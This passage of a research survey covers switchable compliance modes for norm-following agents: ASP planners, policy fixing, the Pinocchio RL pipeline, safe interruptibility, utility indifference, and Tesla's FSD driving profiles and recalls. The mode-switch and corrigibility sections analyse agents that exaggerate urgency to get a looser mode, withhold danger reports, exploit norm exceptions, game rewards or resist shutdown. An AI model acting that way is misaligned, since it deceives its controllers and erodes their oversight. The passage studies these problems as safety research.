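The "learned information" is a prediction that assumes the robot did exactly what it had planned and each action had its expected effect. An APIA agent, by contrast, observes the world after every action and works out what it has missed. Inclezan and colleagues deliberately simplified their planner by assuming that the starting situation is fully known and each action's result is certain, and the mining simulation works the same way. If a tunnel collapsed at step 4, the second run would still have the robot collecting the silver at step 6. A real robot using this architecture would need sensor readings in place of the predicted facts, and would have to replan when the two disagreed as well as when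 the controller intervened.

Glaze and Inclezan also made a graphical interface. A user picks one of ten mining scenarios, an initial mode and up to two switches, entering a mode and a step for each switch. The program then displays the complete plan. This suits a policy maker, who can try the same switch at step 3 and step 4 and compare the results. It is less like the situation of a rescue controller, who would learn of the emergency halfway through and have to decide at once. The simulation has only one agent, so nobody else in the mine is relying on the robot to stay out of the high-risk centre when the controller switches it to Risky. Glaze and Inclezan leave simulations with several agents to future work.

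### Run times

Each switch requires another run of the solver, which slows the simulation. Glaze and Inclezan ran every test ten times on a laptop-class processor and averaged the running times, which include the time taken by the Python program. The table shows some of their figures for one mining scenario, in which every switch came at step 2.

| Mode or switch | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
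| Safe | 1.7 |
| Normal | 1.4 |
| Risky | 0.2 |
| Safe to Normal | 2.6 |
| Safe to Risky | 1.9 |
| Risky to Safe | 1.5 |

The Risky mode is fast because it compares only two measures. Switching from Safe to Risky therefore added only about 0.2 seconds, while switching from Risky to Safe added more than a second. The shorter delay is useful in emergencies, when a controller is most likely to want the looser Risky mode quickly.

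A run with a switch can take slightly less time than two complete runs because the run after the switch has fewer steps to plan. In the ninth scenario, the program took 1.20 seconds with switches at steps 2 and 4, and 1.09 seconds with switches at steps 3 and 6. Glaze and Inclezan suggest that the later switches left the solver less to plan.

They also tested the fourteen layouts of the nine-room building. The program took about 7 to 10 seconds with one mode and 13 to 16 seconds with one switch, so a switch roughly doubled the time. The extra time was small for the change from Safe to Risky in the mine but not in these tests, although Inclezan and colleagues had called it small.

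Glaze and Inclezan report that the results from the building confirmed their findings from the mine, but the Risky mode had almost no speed advantage in the building. It was the fastest mode in ten of the fourteen layouts, never by more than a quarter of a second, and the slowest in two. A controller in the building would wait about as long for a Risky plan as for a Safe one.

A robot already at work would have computed its first plan before the switch, so only the second run would delay it, by about seven seconds in the building. The simulation doesn't model time passing while the solver works, so it doesn't cover what the robot should do in the meantime. If the robot carried on with its old plan, it might take the step that made the switch useless, as in the mine, and if it stopped, it might be standing next to a fire. A faster planner would reduce the problem. Tummala and Inclezan's planner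 was many times faster in the same layouts, although it ran on a different computer and with different modes.

### The usability study

Glaze and Inclezan asked six people to try the interface. They explained the mine and the basics of planning to the participants, who then downloaded the program, ran all ten scenarios with various modes, and rated eight statements from 1 to 5.

All six gave the highest rating for how easy it was to change modes. Ratings for understanding the plan and for the usefulness of the grid pictures both averaged 4.5. The lowest averages were 3.6 for the look of the interface, 3.67 for the clarity of the error messages and 3.83 for how easily the program downloaded and ran. The download ratings also varied the most, possibly because one or two of the six had a technical problem.

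These ratings concern the interface and suggest that choosing a mode and a step from a menu is easy. In an emergency, a controller needs to predict what the robot will do after a switch, which is harder than understanding a plan already on the screen. The study didn't test whether participants could make such predictions, or decide under time pressure when to switch and to which mode.

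## Learning agents: new norms after training and the effects of expecting a switch

The planners described so far keep their norms separate from the search for a plan. When a controller adds a norm or changes the mode, the solver runs again and finds a new plan. A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, and no part of what it learns necessarily corresponds to a single norm.

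### Why a new norm may mean retraining

During training, a reinforcement learner receives a numerical reward after each action. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as it can. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate in each situation. This mapping from situations to actions is its learned policy.

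Designers can make a learning agent follow a norm by subtracting reward for each breach during training. But the agent's value estimates then combine the value of the task with the penalties for breaches, so designers can't add or remove a norm by editing a line. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed, which no rule forbids. To add a norm against this, its designers would ordinarily have to retrain it, which is expensive and takes too long for a car already on the road.

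### Policy fixing: correcting the learner with a planner

Adam and Eiter leave the learned policy unchanged and use an answer set program to correct its choices while the agent works. They intend this as a stopgap until someone has trained a new policy that includes the norm.

The running example is a game called Gardener, in which an agent crosses a grid to a target as fast as it can. Some cells contain plants or frogs, which die if the agent steps on them. The plants stay still and the frogs move unpredictably. After training, someone adds the norm "do not kill".

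A policy fix is a new policy that minimizes the worst-case total penalty for future breaches. If several policies do equally well, the fix is the one closest to what the agent learned. A fix is strict if it rules out further breaches. Adam and Eiter also define a utility-based fix, which maximizes expected reward minus penalties, so the agent may accept a breach for a large enough reward.

Working out a fix for the agent's whole future would take far too long, so the program looks only k steps ahead. It goes through these steps:

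1. It receives the agent's current situation, along with the learned policy's ranking of the available actions.
2. It generates possible sequences of k actions.
3. It checks each sequence against every way the surroundings could change, such as every move the frogs could make.
4. It discards the sequences that could lead to a breach or, if the designer allows breaches, adds a penalty for them.
5. It picks the best remaining sequence, using the learned ranking to choose between sequences with equal penalties.
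6. The agent carries out the first action, and the program starts again.

To save time, the program can ignore everything beyond a radius of r cells around the agent. In the experiments, Adam and Eiter used utility-based fixes, because an agent limited to strict fixes can get stuck when none exists. They tested the method on Gardener, on Pac-Man with a norm against eating ghosts, and on a network router choosing which content to keep in memory. The table gives some averages for the two games and the totals for one router scenario.

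| Test | What they counted | Learned or standard policy alone | With policy fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener, 1,000 plants | Plants killed | 11.2 | 6.0 with k = 1, 2.7 with k = 6 |
| Gardener, 250 plants and 250 frogs | Plants and frogs killed | 6.8 | 3.3 with k = 1, 1.5 with k = 6 |
| Pac-Man, largest maze | Ghosts eaten | 2.28 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Router, first scenario | Norm breaches | 524 | 52 |

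The router followed a standard rule for discarding content rather than a learned policy, so the test shows only that the method works outside grid games.

Compliance reduced Pac-Man's score, because eating a ghost earns 200 points. With the best settings, the average score fell from 2,581 to 2,212, though the share of games won rose from 81 to 88 percent. Some breaches were unavoidable. In one router scenario, so much high-priority content arrived that the router had to discard some of it too early, and breaches of the norm against doing so fell only from 95 to 88.

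In Pac-Man the average time per fix was at most 54 milliseconds, but frogs on a large grid slowed the program. With k = 6 and a radius of three cells, the program took an average of 1.4 seconds per step. With a radius of five, it took 6.5 seconds per step and almost 55 seconds to start, and the agent killed slightly more plants and frogs than with the smaller radius.

The method also requires someone to describe the domain in logical rules, including everything the frogs might do. Designers often choose reinforcement learning because they don't have such a description.

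### The Pinocchio pipeline: a switch for each norm

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains the agent on its norms from the start, with a switch for each norm. The architecture, π-NoCCHIO, gives the agent an adviser that contains a model of each interested party. These models supply arguments about whether a norm applies. In the main example, a norm forbids a self-driving taxi from stopping on the road. The taxi company's model supplies an argument for exempting taxis, and the police's model supplies one that removes the exemption if there is a parking space nearby.

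After each action in training, the adviser reports any violations. The agent estimates reward and violations separately. It first narrows its options to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose the agent drives a taxi in a city with a 50 kph limit, and a customer is waiting near a parking space. Stopping on the road is worth 100 points and driving to the space at 70 kph is worth 80, but each breaks a norm. Driving there at 50 kph is worth 60 points, and at 30 kph it is worth 40. The taxi drives there at 50 kph because that earns the most points without breaking a norm.

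After training, the agent no longer needs the adviser. A controller can set each norm to "on", which enforces it regardless of exceptions, "off", which suspends it, or "none", which leaves the usual exceptions in place. The agent observes the setting as part of its situation, and it learns how to act under each one because the setting changes at random during training. Designers can withhold the switch for sensitive norms so that the controller cannot change them.

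In one test, the program forced the speed limit on with a probability of 10 percent, even when an exception would have lifted it. Alcaraz watched the trained taxi and found that it complied. The test covered only tightening a norm, so it doesn't show how well the taxi responds when a controller turns one off.

Alcaraz also describes a tolerance margin, which lets the agent consider actions whose expected violations are slightly above the minimum. With a tolerance of one violation, the taxi cut across a pavement that the strict version drove around. The margin is close to a compliance mode, but Alcaraz set it in advance.

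The two designs let a controller change different things after training:

| Change | Policy fixing | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|
| Add or reword a norm | Yes, by editing the program | No, because the agent never trained with it |
| Suspend a norm | Only a norm in the program, since habits from training remain | Yes, unless the designers withheld the switch |
| Change how much a breach counts | Yes, by editing the penalty | Not tested after training |

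Policy fixing therefore suits a norm that nobody foresaw, such as the one about cyclists, while Pinocchio suits a known norm that a controller may need to turn on and off quickly.

### When an agent gains by waiting

In another of Alcaraz's tests, the taxi learned to exploit an exception that let it exceed the speed limit in the evening if it had a passenger. It was not penalized for time spent without a passenger. After training, the taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger so that it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during COVID lockdowns so that they would be allowed outside.

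An expected mode switch creates the same opportunity. Glaze and Inclezan's mining robot needs 14 steps to collect the three ores in Safe mode and 7 in Risky mode. It is never told in advance that its mode will change. If it were told that Risky mode would begin at step 3, it could stand still for three steps and then take the Risky route, finishing in 10 steps instead of 14.

Fetching the gold, however, is a better use of those three steps than standing still. An unaware robot does this and, after the switch, finishes in eight. Waiting helps when the switch comes later. Suppose Risky mode begins at step 6, when the unaware robot has the gold and is partway round the long, low-risk route to the silver. It finishes in 12 steps. A robot that expected the switch would fetch the gold, go to the iron and wait there for two steps. At step 6 it would take the iron, cut through the high-risk centre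 to the silver and finish in 10.

If the switch never came, the waiting robot would need 16 steps and the other 14. With a probability p that the switch comes at step 6, the expected numbers of steps are:

- waiting: 10p + 16(1 − p) = 16 − 6p
- starting the long route: 12p + 14(1 − p) = 14 − 2p

Waiting is better if p is above one half. At exactly one half, both choices take 13 steps on average, but a robot that could make the switch certain would finish in 10. It would therefore gain by persuading the controller to loosen the mode, perhaps by exaggerating the task's urgency, and it could send that message during its two idle steps. The simulated robot has no action for sending such a message, but a robot that reports to its controller would have one.

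*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem that an agent acting on its current values while people are still setting its future ones has a motive to manipulate the process. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent that learns from corrections may manipulate people into removing safety barriers.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example in which the agent controls the event directly. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults and later earns a reward for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. Humans check only one percent of the guests. A robot that only handed out wristbands would give them to guests who looked old enough, and one that only sold drinks would serve only guests with wristbands. A robot that does both jobs gives everyone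 a wristband, because the rewards from later sales outweigh the small risk of a penalty.

### Breaking norms before a stricter mode arrives

An agent that expects a stricter mode may hurry to do what that mode will forbid. Suppose a robot in Risky mode stands in a corridor, with one ore a step to its left in a low-risk location and another two steps to its right in a high-risk one. Collecting both ores takes six steps if the robot goes left first and seven if it goes right first.

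Now suppose Safe mode begins at step 4. A robot that went left first is still one step from the high-risk location and can no longer enter it, so it ends up with one ore. A robot that knew about the switch would go right first and get both. In Glaze and Inclezan's design, the program evaluates each past action under the mode in force at the time, so entering the high-risk location before the switch would not count against the robot. The robot would also gain from delaying the switch if it could, for instance by withholding a report of danger.

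Alcaraz tries to prevent norm avoidance by making the agent track whether it caused an exception itself. In one test case, a tram that may speed only when it is late lingers at a stop to make itself late. Alcaraz compared three versions of the remedy in six small cases. The versions behaved correctly in four, five and six cases, while an agent that simply maximized its reward did so in one.

This would help against a robot that talks its controller into a looser mode, if the program could recognise the persuasion as the cause. It would help less against a robot that waits for a switch that would happen anyway. The two versions that worked better also rank complying with a lifted norm above reward whenever the agent can still reach its goals. A mining robot built that way would take the 14-step route even in Risky mode, so the controller would gain nothing by loosening the mode.

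### Safe interruptibility

An interruption, in which a person briefly takes over and the agent then resumes its task, is a simpler case than a mode switch. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, ask how to keep interruptions from influencing what an agent learns. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time when the robot is outside, and a person then has to shut it down and carry it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

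Their solution is to temporarily replace the agent's behaviour during an interruption, without changing its observations or rewards. An interruption scheme has three parts: a function I that gives the probability of starting an interruption in a given situation, a substitute policy to follow during it, and a number θ that limits how often the agent responds to interruptions. When I = 1, the agent follows the substitute policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise. θ starts below 1 so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1.

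An agent is safely interruptible if, for any triggers and any substitute policy, there is some such schedule for θ under which its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for an agent that nobody will interrupt again. Interruptions can therefore bias the agent early in training, as long as the bias disappears.

Q-learning meets this definition and standard Sarsa, a similar method, does not. Suppose the agent takes an action, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. Each method moves its estimate for the action towards a target, in which γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards:

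- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest estimate for any action in s′
- Sarsa: r + γ × the estimate for the action the agent actually takes in s′

An interruption changes which action the agent takes, so it affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two situations and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The agent can stay in the first situation for a reward of 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, or move to the second for a reward of 1 per step, worth 2 in total. In the second situation, however, an interruption may force it to take an action that earns nothing.

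Suppose the interruption happens half the time. Q-learning's target for moving is always 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the agent learns to move. The forced action is worth 1, so Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 when an interruption occurs and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.75. This is less than the 1.8 for staying, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by computing Sarsa's target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption has forced a different one.

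These proofs assume that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and that it keeps trying every action. Interruptions can't be so frequent that they prevent this exploration. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealized agent in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), like Sarsa, policy-gradient methods, which adjust the learned policy directly, are not safely interruptible by default.

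### Utility indifference

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions. An agent that plans ahead could still anticipate a switch, and utility indifference is a way to remove its reason to care whether the switch happens. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. The system would normally have a reason to seize the detonator, so Armstrong changes its utility function, the numbers it assigns to outcomes, to make it indifferent to the explosion.

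For a given history up to some event, let U₁ be the agent's expected utility if the event happens and U₀ its expected utility if it doesn't. If the event happens, the agent replaces its utility u with u − U₁ + U₀. Its expected utility is then U₀ in both cases, so it gains nothing by making the event more or less likely.

The mining robot that may switch to Risky mode at step 6 shows the effect. Its utility here is the number of steps it takes, and fewer is better.

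| Choice before step 6 | Steps if the switch comes | Steps if it doesn't | Corrected score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait beside the iron | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Start the long route | 12 | 14 | 14 |

With the correction, the robot starts the long route however likely the switch is, as a robot unaware of the switch would, and it no longer gains by persuading the controller. After the switch, the correction is a fixed amount, so the robot still looks for the shortest Risky plan. The corridor robot would likewise take the low-risk ore first and give up the other when Safe mode began. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this aim a seamless transition, in which the agent acts as if it did not expect the change.

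Armstrong himself pointed out some difficulties. The event should ideally be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. If the agent becomes certain that the event will happen, the formula has to compare it with an impossible case, which can require dividing zero by zero. An agent that rewrites its own program might also drop the correction or find a way around it.

The details of the correction matter too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that compensates the agent only once it has reached a state where someone can press the button, so the agent may still avoid such states. The LessWrong entry *utility indifference* describes an offset for switching from one utility function to another, equal to the best expected result under the first function minus the best under the second. It adds that people now consider this version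 flawed because of an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and that the minus sign in front of a utility function should make readers suspicious.

Another objection is that an indifferent agent has no reason to prepare for the event. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They wanted a corrigible agent to ensure that any agents it built would also accept shutdown, but *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* reports that they proved their own designs didn't achieve this. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference works under certain conditions, including that the human stays vigilant and can still shut down the agent and anything it has built. But indifference gives the agent no reason to bring those conditions about.

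Later work has offered alternatives. Armstrong and O'Rourke tie the concert robot's reward for drinks to the one percent of guests whose ID a human checks. The robot can't influence or predict which guests are checked, so it does best by treating every guest correctly. The philosopher Elliott Thornley treats shutdown as an engineering problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes one of his proposals, in which the agent would have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and so no reason to resist being turned off. *The Veto Variable* also cites Christiano's argument that rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility stable, but concludes that no result settles the matter and that stable indifference remains an unsolved design problem.

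*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, since it may be acceptable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The same applies to mode changes. A robot that truthfully tells its controller that Safe mode prevents it from reaching an injured person is doing what the controller would want. A robot indifferent to its mode would have no reason to send that message to get the mode changed, so its designers would have to make such reports a separate duty.

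### From interruptions to mode switches

The result about Q-learning also applies if the controller's setting works by overriding the agent's actions. If a policy-fixing program replaced some of an agent's choices while the agent was still learning, Q-learning with enough exploration would still arrive at the policy that is best without corrections, and the agent would not learn to avoid places where corrections happen. Adam and Eiter's experiments don't test this, because the learned policy doesn't change.

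The result does not carry over to a design like Pinocchio, in which the setting is part of the situation the agent observes. Q-learning's estimates do not depend on which action an interruption forces, but they do depend on which situations tend to follow one another. If a norm often comes on in the evening during training, the agent may learn to do forbidden things in the afternoon, before the norm comes on. The switching in Alcaraz's test was random, so the taxi had no such pattern to exploit, though it could still learn how likely a switch was. A real controller's decisions would probably follow a pattern.

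Safe interruptibility also aims for the agent to go back, after an interruption, to behaving as if nobody would interrupt it again, so its behaviour can be compared with a single best policy. A mode switch changes which behaviour is best and may last for the rest of the task, so the agent has to learn a policy for each mode. Safe interruptibility doesn't cover how the agent should act in one mode when a switch to another is coming.

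Utility indifference is closer to what a mode switch needs. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the goal as a switch between two utility functions. The agent should want to preserve the switch, but not want to press it or to stop anyone else from pressing it. To apply this to compliance modes, a designer would have to express each mode in numbers that can be offset. That is easy when the agent only counts steps, but harder when the modes rank several measures in different orders.

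Neither method deals well with a switch that the controller announces in advance. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem and suggest that they may need a completely different solution, because the agent should prepare for the interruption without resisting it. If a controller tells a mining robot that Safe mode will begin in five steps, the robot should leave the high-risk centre before then, but should not rush into places it is about to lose access to. Keeping the robot unaware of the switch, or indifferent to it, removes its reason to rush in but also its reason to leave early.

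## Driving profiles in Tesla's driver-assistance software

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. The driver can choose a profile that affects how the car drives. From October 2020 until early 2022, a function controlled from the profile settings let the car pass a stop sign without stopping, which is illegal in most US states. The system runs on public roads, so a traffic violation could injure people who did not choose the setting.

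### The rolling stop

Tesla described the function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The car could roll through an intersection only if all of these conditions held:

1. The function was on in the profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
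3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
6. The car had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The car then went through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph. If any condition failed, it came to a complete stop. At 5.6 mph, a driver who expected the car to stop at the line and took a second to react would already be about 2.5 metres past it.

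Accounts differ on which profiles turned on the rolling-stop function. Tesla introduced three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, in October 2021. InsideEVs reported that both Average and Assertive allowed rolling stops, while Axios' *Your Tesla could drive like a jerk* (2022) mentioned them only for Assertive, along with closer following and more frequent lane changes. The recall report names no profile. It dates the function to October 2020, a year before Tesla introduced the three profiles, and doesn't explain how drivers initially turned it on.

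This setting was much narrower than the compliance modes in the planners because it relaxed only one norm, at one kind of intersection and at low speed. The other six conditions applied whatever the driver chose, much like hard limits. But some of them depended on what the software detected, so the car would not have stopped for a pedestrian the cameras missed.

The function drew little attention until 9 January 2022, when The Verge published *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' beta has an 'assertive' driving mode* (2022). Tesla met NHTSA the next day and again on 19 January, and decided on 20 January to recall the software in 53,822 US vehicles. Tesla disabled the function through a software update, planned for release from early February, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

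Tesla estimated that 100 percent of these vehicles had the defect, including any whose driver had left the function off. The defect was the function itself, working as Tesla had designed it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", and Insurance Journal (2022) reported him as saying that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2022), senators objected that Tesla's cars did not follow the rules of the road.

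The update took the choice away from drivers, but it did not ensure that the cars always stopped. A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles after NHTSA asked it to (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, 2023), and the problems included incomplete stops and failures to follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Tesla had already disabled the rolling stop, so these incomplete stops must have had another cause.

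### From three profiles to five

The later profiles mainly affect speed and lane changes. An earlier edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, listed the profiles Chill, Standard and Hurry. A separate setting let the driver set the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit. At 10 percent, for instance, the car could drive at up to 55 mph on a 50 mph road.

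In October 2025 Tesla added a slower profile, Sloth, and a faster one, Mad Max. The US edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes the five profiles as follows:

| Profile | Tesla's description |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and adjusts to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
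| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often |

The driver can switch profiles during a trip by rolling a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. Sloth is the default, but the car keeps the driver's last choice for the next trip.

Tesla defines only the Sloth profile by the legal speed limit, and that definition varies. In the Mexican edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a Sloth car drives "at or below" the limit. Tesla gives no maximum speed for the other four profiles. The release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* state that more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds and that the driver remains responsible for the car's speed. The software also uses posted limits, the speed of nearby vehicles, navigation data and records from other Teslas, so a driver cannot tell from the profile alone how fast the car will go.

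In the same release notes, Tesla explains that the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now changes the profile instead of setting exactly how far the car may exceed the speed limit. Many owners want a maximum speed setting back, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some complained that Standard was too fast, and others that Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. The profiles also changed between software updates, so a driver who had learned how Standard behaved might have to learn it again. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, rejected the request and called such a setting an "anti pattern".

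The percentage gave drivers better control over compliance because it specified how far above the limit the car could go without affecting its lane changes. No current profile guarantees both frequent lane changes and legal speeds. Glaze and Inclezan's Risky mode similarly bundled separate norms. The Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* still includes a percentage, and requires drivers to watch a tutorial and pass a quiz before using the system.

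### What the regulator has asked

NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations on 7 October 2025, about a week before Tesla released the Mad Max profile. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Most reports concern cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since addressed the problem there.

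Later that month NHTSA also asked Tesla about Mad Max mode. Claims Journal (2025) reported that some drivers on social media had described cars in this mode exceeding the speed limit. NHTSA confirmed that it was seeking information and said that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

In December the regulator sent Tesla a long set of questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the regulator had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. The violations it listed were running red lights, driving the wrong way, using lanes improperly and ignoring signals or signs at railroad crossings. Speeding was not among them, although the profiles affect speed most directly.

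For each incident, NHTSA asked for 33 pieces of information, including the software version, the type of violation and whether the driver had bought the system, subscribed to it or was on a free trial. The list did not include the driving profile, but Tesla might still supply it, because NHTSA also asked for vehicle logs and any other important details about each crash. To tell whether violations are more common in Mad Max than in Chill, NHTSA would need to know the profile used in each incident and how far people drive in each profile.

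Tesla needed more time to answer. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), in January the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand, many of them unrelated to traffic violations, and could check about 300 a day. In a March memo, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 17 April to describe the individual crashes. NHTSA was still collecting evidence at that point and had not announced whether the software was defective. The memos do not show what it did with Tesla's answers.

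NHTSA had other inquiries open too. One, which it upgraded in March 2026, concerns crashes in poor visibility, as Electrek reported. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, which the agency began to consider in October 2026, alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed near schools while the automated driving system is on. That system is separate from the supervised software, so these allegations are not evidence about the profiles.

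### Which violations involve a profile

The rolling stop is the clearest case of a setting that led to violations. Tesla reported that the car came to a full stop unless the function was on in the profile settings. Tesla's release notes also show that the more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds, but not how often drivers who use them break the speed limit.

The evidence that Mad Max causes other violations is weaker. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* repeats reports of cars driving at least 15 mph over the limit and running stop signs. A higher maximum speed could explain the speeding. But nothing in Tesla's description of Mad Max concerns stop signs, and cars had missed stops before that profile existed. Testing whether Mad Max makes missed stops more likely would require driving the same route many times in each profile with the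 same software version.

Violations since then don't settle the matter either. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, reports on tests around Brussels by a Belgian road-safety group. The cars exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal. A driver's setting could have caused the speeding, but so could the software misreading a speed sign. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, describes a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. That alone doesn't show which profile the driver had chosen or whether it affected the crash.

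### How the software represents traffic norms

The seven conditions for a rolling stop look like a rule that a programmer could write for a planner as an exception to the norm about stop signs. They show that Tesla could describe this behaviour as a separate function and switch it off, but the program may not have contained the norm itself. A programmer could have written the conditions as a simple test for whether to brake to a halt, without recording that the law requires a stop.

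Tesla reveals little about how the current software works. According to Tesla's manual, the car's computer uses neural networks to process camera images and make driving decisions. The profile could be an input to a network that learned a different driving style for each setting, much as Alcaraz's taxi learned to respond to switches for its norms. It could also be a number that ordinary code uses to cap the speed a network proposes. With either design, the car could drive at 45 mph in a 40 mph zone without the software having to weigh the benefit of speeding against the seriousness of the breach.

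The Jalopnik article goes too far in concluding, from the cameras' ability to read signs, that the software deliberately breaks the law. The cameras might have missed a particular sign. Or the software might have recognised the sign and driven past it because it had learned to imitate drivers who do the same, without checking its plan against any rule.

NHTSA asked Tesla for information that could separate some of these possibilities. For each crash, it requested a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes what the system perceived and planned to do. The timeline would show whether the car failed to detect a red light or detected it and planned to go anyway, though it might not show why the car planned to go. NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain how the system is designed to respond to signals and signs, and how consistently it obeys traffic laws.

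Tummala and Inclezan's planner is much easier to check than Tesla's software. Anyone with the map, the norms and the mode can calculate the car's route and list each breach, whereas people outside Tesla mostly have to infer a profile's effect from how the cars drive. The rolling-stop feature worked like a compliance mode, because it determined whether the car would obey a particular norm. The speed profiles have effects similar to those of a compliance mode, but it is unclear whether the software is norm-aware.

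### The driver's preference and other people's safety

There is a reasonable case for letting a car drive as people ordinarily do. Other drivers can anticipate a car more easily if it keeps up with traffic, and they may be provoked to overtake one that sticks to the limit while everyone else drives slightly faster. Inclezan and colleagues had a similar worry about their slow simulated cars. Tesla's Standard profile adjusts to the flow of traffic, which may make the car more predictable to other drivers.

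This argument gives little support to the rolling stop. The function worked only when the software detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, so there was hardly anyone who would find a rolling car more predictable. It mainly gave the people in the car a slightly quicker trip, and the main risk was to somebody the software had missed, who might have stepped into the road expecting the car to stop at the sign. Pedestrians also can't see which profile a driver has chosen, so two identical Teslas could behave differently at the same sign without warning.

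Safety advocates interviewed by Streetsblog (2022) objected to Tesla offering drivers a choice of illegal behaviour. A driver may accept some extra risk for themselves, but not for the people crossing the road, whom a stop sign also protects. The law requires drivers to stop whichever profile they choose.

A driver who turned on the rolling stop decided once, and the software then applied that decision at every intersection that met its conditions. To prevent a particular rolling stop, the driver had to notice in time that the car was not going to halt, and brake. Someone defending Tesla could argue that every ordinary car also lets its driver roll through a stop sign, and that regulators don't recall cars for allowing it. But in an ordinary car, the driver decides what to do at each intersection after looking at it.

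Tesla's current manual makes that sort of supervision sound difficult. It tells drivers never to predict when the car will stop or continue through an intersection, and to be ready to act immediately. The driver is still legally responsible for what the car does. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that a driver caught speeding in Colorado blamed the software, and that police released a video of the stop to warn other motorists.

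NHTSA scrutinizes the software's behavior even though the driver is responsible for the car. In its inquiry into traffic violations, the agency is examining whether the software sometimes acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no chance to supervise it. In the rolling-stop recall, Tesla had to remove the function even though drivers could turn it off and remained responsible for stopping.

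## Language models that take their safety rules from the deployer

The controller of a language model can tell it in words which rules to relax, whereas a Tesla driver can choose among five profiles but can't give the car such instructions. This is possible because a language model is a program trained to continue a text, and the controller's instructions are part of that text. The controller is usually a deployer, a business or other organisation that builds its own service on a model somebody else trained. It puts its instructions in the system prompt, a passage at the start of each conversation that end users may never see, and can edit them without retraining the model.

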